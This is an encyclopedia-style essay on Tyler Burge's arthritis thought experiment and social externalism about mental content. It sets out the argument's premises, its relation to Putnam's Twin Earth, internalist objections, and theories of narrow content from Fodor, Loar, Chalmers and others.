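# Burge's arthritis thought experiment and social externalism about mental content

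## The patient, his counterpart and the argument

The arthritis thought experiment is an argument in the philosophy of mind that the content of a person's beliefs depends partly on how other people in the community use words. The American philosopher Tyler Burge presented it in *Individualism and the mental* (1979), and philosophers now call its conclusion social externalism. The rival view, internalism, which Burge calls "individualism", holds that facts about the person alone settle what that person believes, wishes or fears.

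Burge was arguing against both philosophers in the tradition of Descartes, who looked for the mind in private thoughts and experiences, and behaviourists, who looked for it in what people observably do. Both groups took the single individual as the thing to study. Writers influenced by Hegel gave social institutions a large part in shaping thought, but Burge complained that discussions of social factors had tended to be obscure or metaphorical. He used one everyday example, the arthritis case, to argue that social factors help shape what a person thinks.

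### The case in three steps

The patient is a man who knows he has had arthritis for years. He believes that the arthritis in his wrists and fingers hurts more than the arthritis in his ankles, that stiffening joints are a symptom of arthritis, and that it is better to have arthritis than liver cancer. He is intelligent and speaks English competently. He tells his doctor that he fears his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, a definition he could have found in any dictionary. The patient is surprised, but he gives up the idea and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

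Nothing about the case so far is unusual, including how the belief is reported. The content of a belief is what a person believes, as distinct from the act or state of believing it, and English usually reports content with a that-clause. The patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. This belief is false, but it still seems to be about arthritis, and he holds it alongside dozens of true ones.

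In the second step, Burge imagines the same man living in a different community. From birth until he speaks to his doctor, the man has the same diseases, bodily processes and sensory stimulation as in his first life. He makes the same movements, and he hears and utters the same word forms at the same times. He has the same pains, mental images and silent rehearsals of words. In both lives he picked up "arthritis" from casual conversation or reading, never encountered anything that counted for or against applying it to a thigh, and applied it there because the symptoms were roughly like those in his hands and ankles. Burge describes all this without mentioning what any of the man's states are about, since that is what is in dispute.

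The difference lies in the people around him. In the imagined community, doctors, dictionary writers and informed lay people apply "arthritis" to inflamed joints and to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the kind in his thigh. Commentators call this wider ailment "tharthritis". The man in this community is the patient's counterpart. The two lives differ once the doctor answers, because the counterpart's doctor has no mistake to correct. Burge needs them to match only up to that point, and he remarks that the patient could have dropped dead on first voicing his fear.

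In the third step, Burge judges that the counterpart lacks some, and probably all, of the beliefs that we would report with the word "arthritis". He does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, or that his father had arthritis. It is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept of arthritis, the component of thought that the patient uses in thinking about the disease. Nobody taught it to him, since the word "arthritis" in his community does not mean arthritis, and Burge stipulates that no other word he knows does either.

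The patient's belief about his thigh is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind*, the counterpart's belief is true because he believes that he has tharthritis there, and he does. Yet the thigh is in the same condition in both cases. If the two men had the same belief, and it was only about the thigh and not about what a word means in their community, it is hard to see how one could be wrong and the other right.

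### Why Burge looks inside the that-clause

Burge (1982), in *Other Bodies*, a sequel to the arthritis paper, describes a man who correctly believes of the apple in front of him that it is wholesome. If the apple were replaced with one that looked identical but was rotten inside, his belief would be false, though nothing in him would differ. Burge does not want to base any argument on such cases, because he thinks we learn little about minds from them. The man thinks the same thing in both situations, that the apple is wholesome, and merely applies the thought to a different object.

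To get a more interesting result, Burge needs a difference in the words that report how the person thinks. The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to. "Aluminium" and "the thirteenth element in the periodic table" have the same extension, so a speaker can swap them in an ordinary statement about masts without making a true statement false. The same swap can make a true report of belief false, because a sailor may believe that many masts contain aluminium without having any belief about the thirteenth element. Philosophers say that "aluminium" occurs obliquely in such a report.

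Words in this position matter to Burge because people rely on them to explain what someone did or to judge whether it was rational. They convey how the person thinks about a thing as well as which thing it is. In the arthritis case, these words have to change. An English speaker who reported the counterpart's fear with the word "arthritis" would misreport it, and the replacement, "tharthritis", has a different extension. If exchanging two words with the same extension can change which belief a sentence reports, then exchanging two words with different extensions leaves very little room for saying that the belief is the same.

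### The premises

Internalists can state their view in terms of supervenience. One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second does. Egan gives roughly this definition in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* and takes Burge to deny that the content of beliefs and desires supervenes on the individual's own properties, described without reference to content.

- P1: The patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh.
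- P2: A counterpart could match the patient in every internal respect while the counterpart's community used the word "arthritis" more widely.
- P3: The counterpart has no belief about arthritis.
- Conclusion: Mental content does not supervene on internal facts.

If P1 and P3 are both true, the two men differ in at least one belief. If P2 is true, they can differ in this way with no internal difference between them, and supervenience forbids exactly that. The comparison looks like this:

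| | The patient | The counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Body, diseases and physical history | Same | Same |
| Movements, words heard and uttered | Same | Same |
| Pains, images and inner speech | Same | Same |
| What "arthritis" applies to in the community | Inflammation of the joints only | Inflammation of the joints and other rheumatoid ailments |
| What he believes about his thigh | That he has arthritis there | That he has tharthritis there |
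| Truth value of that belief | False | True |

P2 is a modest assumption, since a community could surely have grouped its ailments differently, and a man could have lived in it without hearing anything that revealed the wider use of "arthritis". Internalists mostly dispute the other two premises, arguing that the patient never had the concept of arthritis or that he and his counterpart have the same concept.

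Opponents have room to object because Burge does not present the case as a proof. He describes the third step as "an interpretation of the counterfactual case" or an addition to it. Someone could accept every physical and social detail of the story and still describe the counterpart's beliefs differently. Sawyer (2003), who defends Burge in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, agrees that internalist readings of the case are consistent, but objects that they require us to reinterpret a great deal of what people say. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the support for P1 and P3 comes from how well they fit our ordinary practice of saying what people believe. That is respectable support, though an opponent can resist it without self-contradiction.

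### What Burge adds to Putnam

Burge built on the work of the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) imagines a planet called Twin Earth that is very like Earth, except that its seas and lakes contain a compound whose long formula he abbreviates to "XYZ" instead of H2O. XYZ is indistinguishable from water at normal temperatures and pressures, and the inhabitants call it "water". In 1750, chemists on either planet could not yet have told the two liquids apart. A speaker on Earth and a duplicate on Twin Earth may have had the same feelings and the same inner monologue at that time, yet the first speaker's word "water" applied to H2O and the duplicate's to XYZ. Putnam concludes that a speaker's psychological state does not determine the word's extension.

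Putnam's other example uses ordinary trees. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and he admitted that his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he could rely on other members of his community to tell the trees apart. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. On a Twin Earth where the two words were switched, his duplicate would mean beeches by "elm".

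Both examples are about what words mean and pick out. Putnam was willing to suppose that the two speakers in the water case had exactly the same thoughts, but Burge argues in *Other Bodies* that they do not. The speaker on Earth hopes that there is some water within twenty miles. His duplicate has never encountered water or met anyone who has, and no word in his language translates as "water", so it would be a mystery how he came to hope for the same thing. This extension to thought is still disputed. In *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*, Dierig (2025) maintains that Burge's argument from the water case fails but that a different argument from the same case succeeds.

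The arthritis case also requires no difference in the speaker's physical surroundings. Water has an underlying nature, so a speaker can refer to it by pointing at a sample and saying "that kind of liquid". According to Mohan Matthen in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, arthritis is not a natural kind in this sense, because the word covers various joint complaints grouped by a definition rather than a shared nature. The counterpart can therefore live among the same diseases as the patient, in a community that applies the word "arthritis" to a different range of them. Putnam's elm example was already social in this way, since switching the words for two kinds of tree does not change the trees, but Burge extends the point to belief and to a word for something with no hidden essence.

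The patient's shortcoming also differs in kind from Putnam's. Putnam was ignorant about elms in a way that only someone who knows trees could correct, whereas the patient has a misconception about what "arthritis" covers, which a dictionary could have corrected. Burge claims that the patient can think about arthritis despite this misconception. This claim is bolder than Putnam's, and P1 depends on it.

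### What does not follow, and how far the argument reaches

What makes a belief the belief it is and where the belief is located are separate matters. The argument is about the first, so it doesn't show that beliefs are outside the head, although Putnam's slogan that "meanings" just ain't in the head encouraged that reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction with an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. A patch of red skin counts as sunburn only if the sun produced it, and an exactly similar patch with a different cause would not be sunburn, but the sunburn is still on the skin. In the same way, the patient's belief can be a state of the patient, located wherever his other mental states are, while the usage of doctors and dictionary writers helps to make it a belief about arthritis. That usage doesn't have to act on him to do this, since the counterpart's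 brain is the same as his even though the counterpart lives among people who speak differently.

The argument also does not show that all content is social. P1 to P3 concern one man and one concept, and a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that content always supervenes on internal facts. Michael McKinsey, a critic of Burge's argument, objects to the common assumption that the case shows that the truth of every belief report depends on the believer's social and linguistic surroundings. Burge himself suggests in *Other Bodies* that a person who had dealings with water, and held a few elementary true beliefs about it, could probably have the concept of water even if no other speakers existed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* identifies five separate arguments against internalism in his work. The social argument is the earliest, and the latest is based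 on causal relations between a perceiver and the physical environment.

Within those limits, Burge thinks the argument applies very widely. He says it does not depend on what kind of word "arthritis" is. The 1979 paper, in a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, lists other kinds that would have served: words for artifacts, natural kinds, colours, social roles and historical styles, as well as abstract nouns and verbs for actions and physical movements. Someone who calls overstuffed armchairs "sofas" could replace the patient. Burge needs only a person to whom we can intuitively attribute a thought containing a concept that the person understands incompletely. An ordinary factual mistake does not appear to be enough. If the patient wrongly believed that his neighbour had arthritis, he would be mistaken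 about the neighbour, not about what arthritis is. But incomplete understanding is common, and by 1982 Burge said that virtually no beliefs or other such attitudes can be explained in purely internalist terms.

Burge later argued for a similar conclusion without relying on incomplete understanding. In a 1986 paper, which Sawyer discusses, he imagines a man who knows how people use the word "sofa" but comes to suspect that sofas are really works of art or religious objects. His counterpart lives among things that look just like sofas but really are works of art or religious objects. The man has an eccentric theory about sofas, but he understands the word, so Sawyer concludes that social externalism need not rest on incomplete understanding. The arthritis argument does rest on it, because P1 credits the patient with a concept he partly misunderstands.

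## Does the patient have the concept of arthritis?

In a passage that Sawyer quotes, Burge calls the possibility of incomplete understanding "the key to the thought experiment". It is the key because nothing in the patient's head restricts "arthritis" to the joints. If his belief is nevertheless about arthritis, and not about some wider ailment, then something outside his head must restrict the word, and Burge's candidate is the community's usage. A patient who knew the dictionary definition would make a weaker example, since an internalist could say that his own understanding restricts the word.

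*Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'* (McKinsey, 1993) describes a reversed case that Burge also considered, in which the patient understands "arthritis" perfectly. His counterpart thinks of it in the same way but lives where doctors apply the word to any rheumatoid ailment, and is surprised when his doctor tells him he has "arthritis" in his thigh. Burge judged that the counterpart and his doctor would not be using the concept of arthritis. McKinsey finds it absurd that other people's usage could deprive someone of a concept he fully understands. If rheumatologists voted one evening to widen the word's use, someone who had gone to bed knowing only the old definition would surely still have the concept of arthritis the next morning. The comparison is a little unfair, because the sleeper learned the word from people who used it narrowly, whereas the counterpart never met any. Still, the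 reversed case is much less persuasive than the original, which has received nearly all the attention.

Burge does not think every confused speaker has the concept that goes with the word. Wikforss, in *Semantic Externalism and Psychological Externalism*, recalls Burge's example of a person who claims to have orangutans for breakfast, thinking that "orangutan" means a fruit drink, where charity requires us to reinterpret the speaker. The patient's mistake is much smaller, and he otherwise uses "arthritis" competently. Wikforss objects that Burge is selective: if we reinterpret the breakfast speaker to avoid attributing an absurd belief to him, why not reinterpret the patient too? The answer has to be that the two mistakes differ in degree, which is an awkward basis for drawing a line between having a concept and lacking it.

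### What accepting correction does

The patient gives up his view when the doctor corrects him, but this cannot be what made his earlier belief a belief about arthritis. In Burge's story, the actual patient and his counterfactual counterpart already differ in belief before either doctor speaks.

The patient was ready to accept correction all along, and this readiness could help to fix the content of his belief, but only together with the usage he was ready to follow. Burge gives the counterpart the same dispositions, so readiness alone cannot be why the patient's belief is about arthritis and the counterpart's is about tharthritis. The two men differ in the usage that each is ready to follow.

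The patient's acceptance of the correction is better read as evidence that he has the concept. Later in the 1979 paper, Burge treats the patient's willingness to submit to an authority as a sign that he is willing to have his words taken in the normal way. The patient does not complain that the doctor has misunderstood him. Segal, a critic of Burge, notes that the corrected patient appears to credit his earlier self with the concept of arthritis, as most of us do. But the evidence is not conclusive. Wikforss points out that speakers typically accept correction in all such cases, which would include the case of the person who thought an orangutan was a drink.

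Commentators often give deference a larger role. On Wikforss's reading of Burge, the patient's word has its standard extension because he is committed to the community's practice, meaning that he stands corrected by the experts. Buckley's *Social Externalism, Segal and Contradictory Intuitions* quotes the philosopher David Kaplan, who describes speakers as consumers of words that come "prepackaged with a semantic value" and holds that using them requires an intention to comply. Burge's description of the case mentions no such intention. According to Buckley, Burge does not need experts either, since a competent speaker can defer to the community about words on which nobody is an expert. Burge's text therefore supports treating the correction as evidence, but it does not rule out that a standing readiness to defer is also a condition of having the concept.

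### Four other descriptions of the belief

In the third part of his paper, Burge responds to people who would describe the patient's belief differently. They could say that the belief is only about a particular ailment, which philosophers call a *de re* belief ("about the thing"). On this view, the patient believes something of the condition in his thigh, just as one can believe of a particular apple that it is wholesome, and the word "arthritis" merely helps us identify what his belief is about. According to McKinsey, Burge replies that the word also characterises the patient's own viewpoint, because he thinks of the condition in his thigh that it is arthritis. His belief therefore still involves the concept that the reinterpretation was supposed to remove.

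The patient only half understands the word "arthritis", but his belief still seems to have a definite content. If it were indeterminate between arthritis and tharthritis, it would be neither plainly true nor plainly false, yet he and the doctor both treat it as plainly false. Someone can have an incomplete grasp of a concept that is itself complete.

A more popular proposal is that the patient uses a private concept that covers ailments in the thigh as well as in the joints. His belief would then be true, and he would have no reason to abandon it. He could tell the doctor that they were talking about different ailments. Instead, he is surprised and accepts the correction, which makes sense if he thinks he was wrong about the ailment the doctor is talking about.

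The last proposal is that the patient's error is only about a word, because he wrongly thinks "arthritis" is the name for what he has in his thigh. This could explain how he and his counterpart have the same thought when only the counterpart's is true. If each man believes "I have what people here call 'arthritis'", the patient is wrong and the counterpart is right because "here" refers to different communities. The patient surely does have a false belief about the word, but he can also have a false belief about his thigh. He went to the doctor because he was afraid of a disease, and once corrected he asks what is wrong with his leg. In *Other Bodies*, Burge likewise sees no reason to think that the meaning of "water" involves any reference to the word "water".

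These replies show that the ordinary description of the patient fits his behaviour well, but internalists still defend versions of most of the alternatives.

### Internalists who reject P1

Crane (1991), in *All The Difference in the World*, holds that the patient and the counterpart share the concept of tharthritis, and that both truly believe they have tharthritis in the thigh. On this view, the patient's only mistake is to think that "arthritis" is the right word for it. This suits an internalist, since two people with the same internal facts then have the same beliefs.

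If we say that the patient has a different concept, we must also reinterpret his other beliefs about arthritis. When he and his doctor both say that arthritis is painful, they are no longer agreeing, because he is talking about a wider class of ailments. If two neighbours buy jars with easy lids because each believes that arthritis weakens the grip, we can give both the same explanation only if both know the definition. Sawyer objects that such reinterpretations make psychological explanations less general. They would also affect many people. Frances (2016), in *The Dual Concepts Objection to Content Externalism*, guesses that hundreds of millions of English speakers use "arthritis" appropriately without knowing its definition.

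Gabriel Segal thinks that we should not trust everyday belief reports this much. In his book *A Slim Book about Narrow Content* (2000), which Buckley quotes, he grants that people tend to say the patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh and the counterpart does not. He thinks it a mistake to take this tendency "too seriously" and build a theory of concepts on it. His argument, as Buckley reconstructs it, has three steps:

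1. The patient accepts "I have arthritis in my thigh" and rejects "I have an inflammation of the joints in my thigh".
2. He is rational, so he must be using "arthritis" and "inflammation of the joints" to express different concepts.
3. Experts use both phrases to express one concept, so the patient does not share the experts' concept of arthritis.

Burge can resist the third step, because he had argued in 1978 that synonyms are not always interchangeable in belief reports. Segal therefore offered a version with a single word that the speaker takes to have two meanings. Frances tells such a story about a teenager who learns that his Uncle Bob had arthritis. At medical school the teenager studies arthritis properly but decides that the word is ambiguous, like "bank". He now says "Uncle Bob had arthritis", remembering his childhood, and also "Uncle Bob didn't have arthritis", thinking of the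 condition in his textbooks. He isn't irrational, so he seems to have two concepts. The one from medical school is clearly the concept of arthritis, so the childhood one must be something else. As a child he was no worse informed than millions of others, so they also seem to lack the concept of arthritis.

Frances thinks the argument fails and that, in any case, externalists are not the only ones who face a problem. Someone who knows little chemistry could easily come to think that "gold" is ambiguous. If being open to this confusion showed that a person lacked the concept, very few people would have the concept of gold.

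Segal's argument also needs a principle that externalists reject: a rational person who accepts one sentence and denies another that differs only in one term must associate different concepts with the two terms. Buckley contrasts him with Joseph Owens, who rejects the principle because it conflicts with the ordinary practice of taking competent speakers at their word. In Owens's view, the principle rests on the Cartesian assumption that people can always discover by reflection whether their beliefs contradict each other. Buckley concludes that Segal begs the question. That seems right, although Owens's appeal to ordinary practice will not persuade Segal either.

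Burge distinguishes a concept from a person's explication of it, meaning the account the person would give of it after some reflection. The patient has the same concept as his doctor but a different explication, which explains how he can be rational while being wrong about a definition. This distinction protects P1, but Burge cared about concepts because they help to explain what people do, and in these puzzle cases the person's explication seems to explain more.

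McKinsey accepts the report that the patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh, but disputes that it shows he has the concept of arthritis. He imagines a doctor who discovers arthritis in a community that has no word for it. The doctor describes this painful condition of the joints to a hypochondriac friend, who bets that he has it in his thigh. We could truly say that the friend believes he has arthritis in his thigh, although he neither understands the concept nor has a word for it. McKinsey concludes that the report only identifies which condition the friend's belief is about, and that the same is true of the report about Burge's patient. If the word "arthritis" described how the patient thinks of the condition, he would have to believe that he has an inflammation of the joints in his thigh, and nobody believes that.

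This last step is the weak one because it assumes that we can replace "arthritis" with its definition when we report what someone thinks, which Burge denies. He could also say that the friend has borrowed the doctor's concept, which would be social dependence in a community of two. Not all internalists find McKinsey's reading natural, either. Segal (2006), in a rough draft titled *Cognitive Content and Propositional Attitude Attributions*, says that we don't understand the report about the patient that way.

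### Rival theories of one disease

Åsa Wikforss rejects P3. In *Social Externalism and Non-Empirical Errors*, she describes the dilemma internalists are usually thought to face. They can either let society determine reference and split content into two kinds, or give the patient a concept of his own, which makes his belief true. She finds neither option attractive. Her alternative, which Sawyer discusses in detail, is that the patient and the counterpart both have the ordinary concept of arthritis.

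Wikforss starts from Burge's own view that experts can be wrong about the things they define. Doctors and the dictionary say that arthritis affects only the joints, but future research might show that the same disease also affects ligaments. We would then say that doctors had learned something about arthritis, not that they had begun talking about a different disease. The counterpart's community could be our own after such a discovery. If so, the two communities have different theories of one disease, and we need not say that the two men have different concepts. The patient may have made an ordinary medical mistake, or no mistake at all.

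Sawyer replies that Burge may stipulate the facts of his own example, and Burge has stipulated that "arthritis", as the patient's community uses it, correctly applies only to ailments of the joints. People inside the story might be unable to tell whether the patient or the dictionary is wrong, but readers know. Sawyer also suggests a way to tell conceptual mistakes from theoretical ones. Someone who calls overstuffed armchairs "sofas" has an incomplete grasp of the concept, because he sorts things wrongly. If he sorted sofas from other things correctly but misdescribed what they are, he would have a full grasp of the concept and a bad theory. The patient applies "arthritis" to the wrong ailments, so his mistake looks conceptual.

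The stipulation answers Wikforss on P3, because the two words do not express one concept if they correctly apply to different ranges of ailments. But it makes P1 harder to defend. The more firmly Burge insists that the restriction to joints is part of what "arthritis" means, the more reason an internalist has to doubt that a man who rejects it has the concept. Wikforss later uses this point, suggesting that we may find it natural to credit the patient with the concept because we do not see his error as conceptual. Sakai's *Incomplete Understanding Without Analyticity* offers a way to ease this difficulty by proposing that a person can understand a word incompletely even if no sentence is true purely by definition.

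### Does the sofa case rescue the conclusion?

Sawyer's other reply uses Burge's 1986 sofa case, which does not depend on incomplete understanding. The man in this case doubts the usual account of what sofas are, but he can still recognise them reliably. He admits that people have sat on some sofas, but he thinks that most would collapse under considerable weight and that the usual talk of furniture hides an entirely different practice. He proposes sensible tests and will accept the results, which show that he is wrong.

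Where his duplicate lives, most of the sofa-like works of art and religious objects, which Burge calls "safos", really would collapse. The duplicate is right about that, but he wrongly assumes that his neighbours, who know what safos are, take them for furniture. The first man is right about his neighbours but wrong about sofas. If Burge is right, the first man has beliefs about sofas and the duplicate has none, because there are no sofas where the duplicate lives and he has had no other way to acquire the concept.

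An internalist cannot say here that the first man lacks the concept because he does not know the definition. Suggesting rival theories does not help either, because the two communities' theories are about different objects.

Segal's draft raises a different problem. Suppose we ask the man whether a long upholstered seat, made only for sitting on, would be a sofa. If he says no, because sofas are by their nature works of art or religious artifacts, then he seems to mean something other than sofa by "sofa". Burge's best answer is to suppose that the man would say yes. The man's theory is then about what the familiar objects happen to be for, which makes it easier to believe that he shares our concept.

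Even so, the sofa case preserves only part of the conclusion. It gives a good reason to deny that mental content supervenes on internal facts, at least for anyone who agrees with Sawyer that a concept's identity depends partly on what it refers to. But it does not isolate the influence of society as the arthritis case does, because the duplicate lives among different objects as well as among people who use a word differently. Sawyer accepts that "broad physical externalism" may be the more accurate name for the result, although the differences include how each community uses its objects. Burge himself took the 1986 argument to show that social practices often do not ultimately determine what someone thinks.

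A sofa-style version of the arthritis case is also not easy to construct. Segal doubts that anyone could hold a plausible theory on which arthritis affects the thigh despite what medical dictionaries say. Wikforss thinks that medicine might one day adopt such a theory. If Segal is right, the claim that usage alone can make the difference still depends on a patient who misunderstands the word "arthritis".

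### How much should intuitions count?

Almost every argument in this debate appeals to what we would naturally say about the patient. Some philosophers doubt that this is good evidence about minds. Noam Chomsky has argued that everyday talk about what people believe serves many shifting purposes, and that a science of language and mind has no reason to adopt its categories. Robert Cummins complained that philosophers treat their reactions to Twin Earth as data and exclude people who do not share them from the discussion.

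Experimental philosophers have tested some of these reactions, mostly with stories about proper names and natural kinds. In a well-known 2004 study, Edouard Machery and colleagues found that American students were more likely than students in Hong Kong to give the answer philosophers expected about whom a name refers to. Experiments on the arthritis case itself are hard to find, and the results about names are a reason for caution but do not transfer directly to it. Burge relies on the very common practice of reporting people's beliefs in words they do not fully understand, and it would be surprising if ordinary speakers did not recognise it. But a poll of ordinary speakers could not settle whether this practice shows what is in a person's mind.

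In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, nearly three in five accepted or leaned towards externalism about mental content, and about a quarter favoured internalism. This is less support for externalism than one might expect from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which says that few now deny Burge's general view. The survey question did not distinguish social from physical externalism, so some of those externalists may agree with Burge about water but not about arthritis.

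## What internalists keep: narrow content and knowledge of one's own mind

Until the doctor answers, the patient and his counterpart behave the same way, so it seems unnecessary to explain one man's visit by a fear of arthritis and the other's by a fear of tharthritis. Many philosophers who accept Burge's argument have therefore looked for a second kind of content that the two men share. Narrow content is content that any internal duplicate of the thinker would have, while wide content depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* calls people who accept both kinds "moderate internalists". Segal and Crane are more extreme internalists, who think ordinary content is itself narrow.

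### Why psychology might need a shared state

Jerry Fodor gave an influential argument for narrow content in 1987. He reasoned that beliefs cause behaviour because of their content, and that what something can cause depends on its intrinsic properties. Wide content is not intrinsic to the thinker, so the content that causes behaviour must be narrow. Fodor compared wide content to a physics that classifies every particle as an "H-particle" when his dime is heads up and as a "T-particle" when it is tails up. Turning the dime over reclassifies every particle but doesn't change what any particle can do. Similarly, living among people who use "arthritis" more widely doesn't seem to change what the patient can do.

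Burge replied that how we classify a state is separate from what acts on it. Other sciences classify things partly by their history or surroundings. Egan points out in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* that geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rocks by their origins. If animals just like pterodactyls evolved today from different ancestors, biologists would count them as a new species. These examples refute Fodor's general claim about science, but they leave open whether psychologists have any reason to classify beliefs widely.

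Burge thought that psychologists already use wide content. They report beliefs with that-clauses, and the arthritis case suggests that these clauses report wide content. He also cited David Marr's theory of vision, which explains how the visual system recovers three-dimensional shapes from flat images on the retina. In Marr's theory, the system relies on assumptions that hold in our environment, such as that most things are rigid. Burge inferred that if different physical conditions had regularly produced the same retinal images, the same internal states would have represented something else. Egan thinks Burge was too confident that Marr's theory involves representational content at all. Even if Burge is right about vision, the example concerns the physical environment, and it gives psychologists no reason to consider how the patient's neighbours use a word.

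Timothy Williamson, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, gives a better reason to care about wide content. He argues that it helps explain what people do later, because by then they will have interacted with their environment. If we know that the patient's belief is about arthritis, we can expect a competent doctor to talk him out of it, but we can't expect the same for his counterpart. Wide content helps explain why the two men later behave differently, but not why they both made the appointment.

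### Three accounts of what the two men share

Brian Loar argued in 1988 that a that-clause is a poor guide to the part a belief plays in someone's psychology. In his example, Paul, an English speaker, believes that he has arthritis in his ankles. In Paris, he hears about a disease called "arthrite" and, not realising that this is French for arthritis, concludes that he has that in his ankles too. We would report both beliefs in the same words, by saying that he believes he has arthritis in his ankles. But if he also believes, in English, that arthritis calls for aspirin, only the belief he formed in English will lead him to take any.

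Loar therefore separated the "social content" reported by a that-clause from "psychological content", which depends on how a belief interacts with other beliefs, with perception and with behaviour. Paul has two beliefs with the same social content but different psychological contents, and the reverse is true of the patient's belief and his counterpart's. We can often grasp psychological content without being able to report it precisely. Loar imagines finding a diary that says "No swimming today; the water is too rough". We would understand why its author stayed out of the water even without knowing whether the diary came from Earth or Twin Earth.

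Paul's case is good evidence that psychologists need something that-clauses leave out, but it is not good evidence that the missing part is narrow. Robert Stalnaker agreed that we must distinguish how the world is according to a thinker from what our reports express, but he saw no reason to think that the first depends any less on the thinker's surroundings. It is also unclear whether a pattern of interactions is content. A belief's content specifies how the world must be for the belief to be true, and a pattern of causes and inferences does not obviously do that.

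Fodor takes narrow content to be a function, a rule that assigns a wide content to each set of surroundings a thinker might have. For the patient's community, the function yields the false content that he has arthritis in his thigh, and for the counterpart's community, it yields the true content that he has tharthritis in his thigh. The two men share this function, and so the same narrow content. The relevant surroundings include those in which a person acquired the concept, so flying the patient to the counterpart's community for an afternoon would not change what he believes.

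Stalnaker and Ned Block objected that Fodor's function is not content, because it has no truth conditions. Suppose a man has a rheumatoid ailment in his thigh. Until we specify a community, the function doesn't determine whether the belief that the patient and the counterpart supposedly share is true of him. Fodor admitted that nobody can state a narrow content, since any English sentence has wide content. By 1995 he no longer thought that psychology needed narrow content.

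One can repair the account by evaluating each output in the surroundings that produced it. The result, which philosophers call a diagonal proposition, is false in the patient's surroundings and true in the counterpart's, so it does have truth conditions. But Block and Stalnaker asked which surroundings we should consider. The man must have the same belief in all of them. If having the same belief only requires having the same inner sentence, we have to include communities where that sentence means that dogs have fur. If it requires the same wide content, we have to leave out the counterpart. And if it requires the same narrow content, the definition of narrow content is circular.

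Chalmers (2002), in *The Components of Content*, avoids this difficulty by asking what a thinker should conclude on learning that his own surroundings are a certain way. Chalmers uses "scenario" for a complete hypothesis about the actual world and the thinker's place in it that the thinker cannot rule out by reasoning alone. A belief's epistemic content divides scenarios into those that would make the belief true and those that would make it false. Its subjunctive content does the same for ways the world might have been, given how it actually is. For example, if it turns out that our lakes have always contained XYZ, then water is XYZ. But given that water is H2O, lakes full of XYZ would have been lakes without water. The account is called "two-dimensional" because each belief has both contents.

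Chalmers applies this to the belief that arthritis sometimes occurs in the thigh. He assumes that the patient uses "arthritis" deferentially, intending at least tacitly to use it for whatever others use it for. If the patient accepts that the people around him apply the word only to a disease of the joints, he should give up his belief. If he accepts that they apply it to an ailment that can occur in the thigh, he should keep it. The counterpart should reason in the same way, so the epistemic content of their beliefs is the same. The subjunctive content differs, because the patient's concept picks out arthritis in every possible world and the counterpart's picks out tharthritis. The same reasoning covers each man's belief about his own thigh:

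| Surroundings | Wide content that Fodor's function yields | Truth value of that wide content | Truth value of the epistemic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Arthritis" applies only to inflamed joints | He has arthritis in his thigh | False | False |
| "Arthritis" also applies to other rheumatoid ailments | He has tharthritis in his thigh | True | True |

The truth values match, but the epistemic content is the only thing the two men share that is itself true or false. Roughly, each man believes that he has in his thigh the ailment his community calls "arthritis". This sounds like the proposal, which Burge rejected, that the patient is only mistaken about a word. Chalmers (2002), in *Reply to Schiffer's "Mental Content and Epistemic Two-Dimensional Semantics"*, answers a similar worry by denying that a thinker needs a further belief about the epistemic content of his concept. The rough description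 is a theorist's summary of how the truth of the patient's belief depends on his surroundings. The patient can worry about his thigh without thinking about how the word "arthritis" works, much as someone can think "I am cold" without thinking about how the word "I" works.

This answers the charge that the patient is thinking about a word, but the account has an odd consequence. A French patient defers to speakers who use "arthrite", so his fear differs in epistemic content from the English patient's, although we would report both fears in the same words. That is the right result for Paul, who has two beliefs, but it means that people who agree often do not share epistemic content. Chalmers accepts this and says that subjunctive content often plays the central role when we are interested in what speakers share. His account therefore adds to Burge's social content without replacing it.

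To describe scenarios, the account also needs words that mean the same to the patient and the counterpart. Chalmers suggests that "philosopher" and "computer" are arguably neutral in this way, and so is "doctor", if the speaker is not deferring to anyone. Burge thinks his argument applies to nearly every kind of word, and if he is right, there may not be enough neutral words to describe a whole scenario.

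### Is any content narrow?

In their 2018 book *Narrow Content*, Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argue that no kind of narrow content is likely to be theoretically useful. They assume that a thought's content and its circumstances should together determine whether it is true. The circumstances must include who is thinking, because two duplicates in identical offices can both think "I am in room 250" when only one of them is. The circumstances must also include the time.

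Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne then imagine Mirror Man, whose brain is perfectly symmetrical. Each half is thinking "Kit is human". In one half "Kit" refers to a person on his left, and in the other it refers to a wax replica on his right. The two thoughts are internally alike, so they must share any narrow content, and they also share a thinker and a time. Yet one is true and the other is false. An internalist could let truth depend on further circumstances, such as location, but Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have counterexamples to that too. They conclude that only an unattractive relativism could save narrow content, such as one on which a content is true or false only relative to a particular thought.

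Some defenders reply that Mirror Man is really two thinkers, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the book has other examples this reply does not cover. A better reply is to let narrow content depend on which particular experiences a person has, as well as on what those experiences are like. Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, suggest that each of Mirror Man's thoughts could pick out its object as whatever caused "this experience", with "this" referring to a different experience in each half of the brain.

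Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne had called this weaker internalism pointless, because it is trivial to construct some way of assigning contents to thoughts that satisfies it. Bourget and Mendelovici answer that internalists are only interested in contents that thoughts really represent, and that it isn't trivial that internal facts determine any of those. I find no fault in this as a defence of the claim that narrow content exists, but it tells us little about what the narrow content of the patient's belief would be.

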